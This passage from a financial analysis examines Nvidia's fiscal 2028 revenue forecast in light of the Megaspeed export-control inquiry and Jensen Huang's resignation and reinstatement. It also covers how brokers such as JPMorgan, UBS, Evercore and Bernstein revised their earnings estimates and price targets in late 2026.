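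Megaspeed is the best-known case. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, US officials are investigating whether some of the chips in its $12 billion of deals reached China, and an associate of Huang's at the company reportedly helped to arrange those deals. Policymakers are examining whether the associate is working for the Chinese government, a claim Huang disputes. Johnson calls Megaspeed a Chinese company, although it is based in Singapore. If its ultimate parent was Chinese, exporters legally needed a license to send it advanced chips, even if the chips never left Southeast Asia. Otherwise, investigators would have to show that the chips went on to China or to a Chinese buyer.

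House Democrats have asked for records on whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). They can issue subpoenas once they take control of the House in January.

In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. He told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing*, but lawmakers indicated that their investigation would continue.

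Huang's two statements are consistent with Nvidia's position, since a company can obey the rules and still have its products smuggled. However, "knowledge" under US export rules includes awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty, and investigators can infer it if a company deliberately ignores warning signs. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule makes "contestable" assertions about whether some earlier deployments for Chinese tenants were legal. The government could use those assertions against data center operators, or possibly their suppliers, even though Wiley says export controls did not previously bar such rentals.

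A fine would reduce Nvidia's profit but not its revenue. The maximum civil penalty for an export violation is generally twice the value of the transaction. Even if all $12 billion of the Megaspeed deals broke the rules, which nobody has shown, the maximum would be $24 billion, a little over a third of Nvidia's third-quarter net income. Actual penalties tend to be much smaller. Seagate, which makes hard drives, agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million over about $1.1 billion of sales to the Chinese company Huawei. The same proportion of the Megaspeed deals would be $3.3 billion.

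Nvidia would have more trouble meeting its forecast if the government made it check every overseas buyer more thoroughly before shipping, or temporarily denied it permission to export. A general ban seems very unlikely, because the government says it wants other countries to use American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) repeats this aim. Longer checks are much more plausible than a ban. Nvidia would have to sell over $17 billion a week by the end of fiscal 2028, so a short delay to even a small share of shipments in January 2028 could reduce its growth by about a percentage point.

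### Huang's resignation and return

- **12 November:** Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director after disclosing personal conduct that broke company standards. Kress became interim chief executive.
- **17 November:** Harvey Jones, the chair, said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang and had hired the recruiters Heidrick & Struggles to find a successor. Huang had said hours earlier that he was willing to return, Kerravala reports. Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls.
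- **23 November:** Nvidia announced that the board had reinstated Huang. It said that senior US officials had given their views and that its independent investigation would continue, according to EconoTimes.

President Trump had already said that bringing Huang back "isn't a bad idea" (Combs, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*). The board changed its mind within six days and has not finished investigating, so Huang could leave again during fiscal 2028.

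### What a change of chief executive could affect

The products and much of the supply for fiscal 2028 don't depend on who runs the company. Vera Rubin is in production, Nvidia has set its roadmap through Feynman in 2028, and Kress said its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. She also gave both the 70% and the 75% forecasts, so the increase did not come from a new, less cautious executive. Kerravala argues that the higher guidance shows Nvidia can operate without its founder. The guidance is reasonable evidence of that for fiscal 2028, but Nvidia gave it after less than a week without him, when its managers had an obvious reason to sound confident.

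A chief executive can change financing more easily. Huang has been more enthusiastic about neoclouds than Kress has, and he could relax her stricter terms to secure more sales late in fiscal 2028, which would increase Nvidia's losses if those customers failed. But the company had reportedly begun to pull back from this financing under Huang, so his return may not change much.

Employees could also leave. Kress acknowledged on the call that staff had "diverse opinions" about events. Nvidia pays many of them partly in shares, and by 17 November the share price had fallen more than 36% in a month, according to Oreskovic. Losing engineers would probably harm Feynman and later products more than Vera Rubin, although Nvidia still needs experienced people to help customers install racks and to fix faults in them.

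Huang's influence is probably greatest in Washington. He spent much of 2025 arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China, and Trump agreed that December to permit H200 sales. With Huang back, Nvidia may have a better chance of getting licenses for China and the five newly restricted countries. The Megaspeed inquiry reduces that chance, since officials who approve a sale now risk having to defend it to Congress. A loss of influence would barely affect Nvidia's base forecast for China, which includes almost no revenue from there, but it could lengthen the delays in Southeast Asia.

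## How analysts changed their models

Just before the November results, analysts on average expected Nvidia's revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, as the company had forecast in August. The new forecast was about 6% above their average in dollars, and JPMorgan, for one, raised its earnings estimates. But the largest changes analysts made in November were cuts to their price targets, mostly because of Huang's resignation and for reasons that had little to do with fiscal 2028 revenue.

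### From revenue to a price target

An analyst usually estimates revenue first and multiplies it by the expected gross margin to get gross profit. Subtracting running costs, such as research, and then tax leaves net profit. Dividing that by the number of shares gives earnings per share (EPS). The analyst then multiplies EPS by a price-to-earnings multiple, which is what investors will pay for each dollar of yearly profit. The result is a price target, usually for a year ahead.

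Brokers write their notes for clients, so outsiders mostly know them through press reports, which often leave out the brokers' previous estimates. JPMorgan's note on the November results is one of the better-reported ones. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 summarized it in *大行评级｜小摩：升英伟达目标价至230美元，维持“增持”评级，短期前景强劲* (2026). The table adds the steps between JPMorgan's published figures.

| Step | Fiscal 2028 | Where the figure comes from |
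|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $741 billion | JPMorgan's reading of Nvidia's forecast |
| Gross margin | 72.5% | Middle of Nvidia's range |
| Gross profit | $537 billion | Calculated |
| Running costs and tax | $122 billion | Calculated as the remainder |
| Net profit | $415 billion | EPS times the number of shares |
| Shares | 24.1 billion | Nvidia's market value divided by its share price |
| EPS | $17.20 | JPMorgan |
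| Multiple | 13.4 | Price target divided by EPS |
| Price target | $230 | JPMorgan |

The market value and share price come from *Nvidia Aktie Prognose* (2026), on the German investment site AktienCheck. The table assumes that JPMorgan's revenue estimate is close to $741 billion and that its price target is based on fiscal 2028 earnings. The amount left for running costs and tax looks plausible, since these came to about $22 billion in the third quarter alone. On these figures, an extra $10 billion of revenue adds about 23 cents to earnings per share.

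The multiple is much less certain than anything above it in the table. In May, Vivek Arya of Bank of America based a $320 target on 28 times his estimate of calendar 2027 earnings, excluding cash, the Miami Herald reported. Calendar 2027 is almost the same period as fiscal 2028. In November, Mark Lipacis of Evercore ISI, an investment bank, used a multiple of 8. Applying those multiples to JPMorgan's $17.20 would give share prices of about $482 and $138.

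### Consensus before and after the forecast

Before Nvidia gave its first forecast in August, analysts expected fiscal 2028 revenue to grow by about 45%, according to FactSet figures in 赵's *2028财年冲刺10000亿美元收入？* The forecast was about $100 billion higher than they expected, Gerut reported. Analysts then raised their estimates by roughly that amount.

JPMorgan calculated that $741 billion was 6% above consensus, which puts consensus at about $699 billion just before the November results. Analysts expected fiscal 2027 revenue of about $411 billion at the time, so they were forecasting growth of 70%, give or take about a percentage point because the 6% is rounded.

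| | Fiscal 2028 revenue | Growth | EPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before the August forecast | $590 billion to $600 billion | About 45% | $12.81 |
| Consensus just before the November results | About $699 billion | About 70% | $15.91 |
| Needed to match the November forecast | $741 billion | 75% | About $16.90 |

The two EPS averages come from AktienCheck and date from about 10 August and 8 November. The site also lists an average of $13.18 for 13 November, which is so close to the August figure that it probably includes many old estimates or covers a different twelve months. The last row is the 8 November average raised by 6%, the same percentage as revenue.

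Analysts seem to have largely adopted Nvidia's August figure of 70%, so their forecasts don't independently support it. The same will be true if consensus now settles at 75%.

The average estimate lags a new forecast because it includes analysts who haven't yet updated their models. The updated estimates that were available were high enough to match 75% growth. JPMorgan's EPS estimate of $17.20 is above the $16.90 in the table, and by 8 December UBS was using about $18 for calendar 2027. Both firms recommend buying the shares, so they may be more optimistic than the average analyst. A consensus EPS well below $16.90 in early 2027 would suggest that analysts doubted the revenue or the margin, unless the share count had changed significantly.

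### The cuts before the results

Ten firms downgraded Nvidia after Huang resigned on 12 November, AktienCheck reports. Others had already done so. Baird, for example, downgraded it to neutral while the board was still investigating Huang, according to *Nvidia stock faces rare downgrades* (Revell, 2026). The table shows the price target cuts made around the resignation and before the results.

| Firm | Old target | New target | Change |
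|---|---|---|---|
| Evercore ISI | $465 | $186 | −60% |
| Bernstein | $400 | $200 | −50% |
| Stifel | $315 | $205 | −35% |
| RBC Capital Markets | $330 | $230 | −30% |
| Yorkville Ives | $300 | $225 | −25% |
| Citi | $285 | $225 | −21% |
| Mizuho | $250 | $220 | −12% |

Most of these figures come from Cameron (2026), *What Nvidia's share price could look like without Jensen Huang*, and 葛 (2026), *华尔街密集调降目标价，英伟达能否扛过大考？* Mizuho at first kept its $250 target, saying Nvidia's supply chain still protected it from competitors, but cut it a few days later over leadership.

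Lipacis at Evercore cut his price target from $465 to $186. The old target was 20 times estimated 2028 earnings of $23.27 a share and the new one was 8 times the same estimate, so he apparently changed only the multiple. He pointed to Apple, whose multiple fell from 38 to 8 between 2007 and 2012 despite strong growth in its business. Apple's share price still more than doubled over those years because its profits grew so fast. Lipacis also expected the investigations of Nvidia to take some time.

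Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein, who had pressed Huang in August about supply and pricing, halved his price target because he was unsure who could succeed Huang. He still thought demand was strong, according to EconoTimes' *Bernstein halves Nvidia price target to $200 on succession doubts* (2026). RBC cited the board's investigation and concerns about national security. Rick Schafer of Oppenheimer withdrew his target and warned that talented staff might leave, 葛 reports.

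Some firms barely reacted. Raymond James kept its $515 target and "strong buy" rating. Morningstar's Brian Colello valued the shares at $310 after Huang's resignation, citing Nvidia's hardware, software and networking. Goldman Sachs had reaffirmed a $300 target on 9 November, three days before he left (Rich, 2026, *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Keeps Buy Rating at The Goldman Sachs Group*).

### The changes after the results

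JPMorgan raised its price target from $215 to $230 and its EPS estimates to $9.66 for fiscal 2027 and $17.20 for fiscal 2028. If it kept the same earnings multiple, its earlier fiscal 2028 estimate was about $16.10, close to the consensus. It warned that questions about leadership, regulation and financing could keep the share price volatile.

Wedbush raised its target from $275 to $293. Its analyst Matt Bryson thought the share price already reflected the leadership risk because it was less than ten times his estimate of fiscal 2028 earnings, according to 金融界's *韦德布什上调英伟达目标价至293美元，称估值已反映黄仁勋离任风险* (2026). 金融界 labels the article as written by AI. Both firms raised their targets by about 7%, roughly the increase expected if they added the higher forecast to their models and changed little else.

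dpa-AFX's *BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft NVIDIA CORP auf 'Neutral'* (2026) reports that Bernstein kept its $200 target after the results. This makes sense because Rasgon had cut the target over the question of who will run the company in five years, which a better forecast for next year doesn't settle. Colello described the period after the results as one of "peak uncertainty".

UBS lowered its price target from $240 to $220, even though the results and the higher forecast were about what it had expected. According to 金融界's *大行评级｜瑞银：降英伟达目标价至220美元，维持“买入”评级* (2026), UBS remained very confident about 2027, partly because Nvidia had added more than $100 billion of supply commitments for delivery that year. That figure seems too high for 2027, because most of the new commitments are for memory over several years. UBS was more concerned about how much growth would slow in calendar 2028, and it trimmed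 its EPS estimate for that year to about $18.80. *Nvidia faces 2028 growth concerns as UBS cuts price target to US$220* (Lyall, 2026) also reports the lower price target.

### How a target can fall while estimates rise

UBS had been raising its target until the autumn. In August it raised the target from $280 to $300, according to dpa-AFX's *UBS stuft NVIDIA CORP auf 'Buy'* (2026). It then cut the target to $240 just before the November results, to $220 after them, and to $170 in December. The table compares UBS's latest figures with its May figures, which come from MT Newswires' *Nvidia's Rubin Chip Production on Track in Q2* (2026).

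| UBS | May 2026 | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPS, calendar 2027 | $14.35 | About $18 | +25% |
| EPS, calendar 2028 | $17.07 | About $18.80 | +10% |
| Price target | $275 | $170 | −38% |
| Target divided by 2027 EPS | 19.2 | 9.4 | −51% |

In May UBS expected revenue of $607 billion in calendar 2027. If the net profit margin is about the same now, EPS of $18 would require revenue of roughly $760 billion, or growth of 80%. Large buybacks would lower that figure by dividing the profit among fewer shares. In May UBS thought Nvidia might commit up to $150 billion to buybacks over twelve months. At $160 a share, $150 billion would retire about 4% of Nvidia's stock and reduce the revenue needed to about $730 billion.

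UBS now expects revenue at least roughly in line with Nvidia's forecast, but values the company at much less. Slower expected earnings growth helps to explain why. In May, UBS expected EPS to grow by 19% from 2027 to 2028, but its latest figures imply about 4% (second row of the table). A share's price also reflects profits in later years, so investors pay a lower multiple of one year's earnings when growth has almost stopped.

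Analysts disagree far more about fiscal 2029 than about fiscal 2028. In August, Simon Leopold of Raymond James thought fiscal 2029 revenue of $1 trillion was possible, which would be 35% more than the $741 billion Nvidia now forecasts for fiscal 2028. FactSet's consensus for fiscal 2029 was then below $750 billion, 赵 reports. By mid-November, LSEG's figures implied that revenue would double between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2029, according to 葛. If fiscal 2028 revenue were $699 billion, it would then grow only about 18% the next year.

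UBS cut its price target for Nvidia to $170 in December, after the company delayed its 10-Q, but kept its buy rating. UBS thought that some investors would stay away while the news continued and that managers or other staff might leave, according to 金融界's *大行评级｜瑞银：下调英伟达目标价至170美元，维持“买入”评级* (2026).

### Forecast, margins and leadership compared

The next table uses JPMorgan's figures to compare the three main reasons for revising a target. The margin row assumes tax of 17%.

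| Cause | Effect on fiscal 2028 EPS | Effect on a $230 target |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $741 billion instead of $699 billion | About +$0.95 | +$13 |
| Gross margin of 72.5% instead of 75% | About −$0.64 | −$9 |
| Multiple one point lower because of leadership risk | None | −$17 |

Lower margins explain very little of what happened in November, because Nvidia had already lowered its margin outlook in August and only repeated it with third-quarter results. Even in August, consensus EPS rose because higher revenue outweighed the lower margin. Leopold thought the new margin range was better than the worst case investors had feared.

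Leadership risk had by far the largest effect. Lipacis cut the multiple by twelve points, and a one-point cut more than cancels the benefit of the higher forecast. The causes overlap a little, though, because an analyst who expects engineers to leave may also expect weaker products and lower sales in 2029, and may account for these by lowering the multiple instead of the revenue estimates.

### What the share price shows

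| Time | Share price | News |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, close | $173.73 | The board was investigating Huang |
| 12 November, open | $150.99 | Huang resigned |
| 12 November, close | $166.19 | |
| 17 November, close | About $155.45 | Results and the 75% forecast followed that evening |
| 18 November, close | $150.96 | First full day of trading after the results |
| 20 November, close | About $125.50 | |
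| 23 November, early trading | $160.54 | The board reinstated Huang |

The prices for 11 and 12 November come from Cameron and 葛. The 17 November close follows from the 2.89% fall that AktienCheck gives for the next day. It also fits the percentage rise in The Bull's *Nvidia Shares Catch A Bid, As Earnings Beat-and-Raise Clears First Hurdle* (2026), although The Bull states a close of $156.14. Jadeja's *NVIDIA Added About $1 Trillion in Minutes on Huang's Return* (2026) reports an early rise of 27.89% on 23 November, which implies the 20 November figure.

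According to Wheatley, Nvidia's shares rose by more than 4% in late trading on 17 November after the new forecast, but they closed lower the next day. Nvidia had also beaten expectations for third-quarter EPS, at $2.68 against $2.48, so the forecast wasn't the only good news. Some of the early rise was probably relief, because investors had wondered whether Nvidia would drop its 70% forecast altogether. The fall the next day doesn't show that they disbelieved the new forecast, since they may have been reacting to the chair's statement on the evening of 17 November that the board had no intention of bringing Huang back.

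The first forecast had a much clearer effect. The shares rose 8.7% the day after Nvidia gave it in August, 赵 reports. It was about $100 billion above consensus, compared with $42 billion in November. Nvidia's market value fell by a third, from $5.49 trillion after that rise to about $3.64 trillion on 18 November, although the company was now forecasting more revenue.

Nvidia's share price rose about $35 on 23 November. If investors had expected growth of only 45% that morning and then fully accepted 75%, their estimate of fiscal 2028 profit would have risen by about $3 a share. Most of the $35 must therefore reflect later years, or a lower risk that something would go badly wrong. Huang's return may also have made the forecast seem safer, but the share price doesn't show how much of the rise came from that.

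UBS kept its price target at $220 that week, according to dpa-AFX's *UBS stuft NVIDIA CORP auf 'Buy'* (2026). The average target in Jadeja's article was $210, compared with about $233 in AktienCheck's on 18 November. The two averages may cover different analysts, but they give no sign that the higher forecast had raised targets overall.

Just before the results, UBS analyst Tim Arcuri concluded that Nvidia's share price made sense only if investors assumed the company would stop growing after calendar 2028 and its margin before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization would fall by 15 percentage points. He called those assumptions "incredibly draconian", according to EconoTimes' *UBS Analyst Tim Arcuri Calls Market’s Nvidia Growth Assumptions ‘Draconian’* (2026). Such a calculation depends heavily on the return investors demand for taking the risk, and Arcuri was recommending the shares.

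UBS's December note included a simpler test of how the shares would be valued if EPS fell by half from its 2027 level of about $18. At $170, they would trade at about 19 times earnings of $9, only slightly above the S&P 500's multiple. An investor could therefore expect Nvidia to meet its fiscal 2028 forecast, expect its profits to halve afterwards, and still consider $170 a fairly ordinary price.
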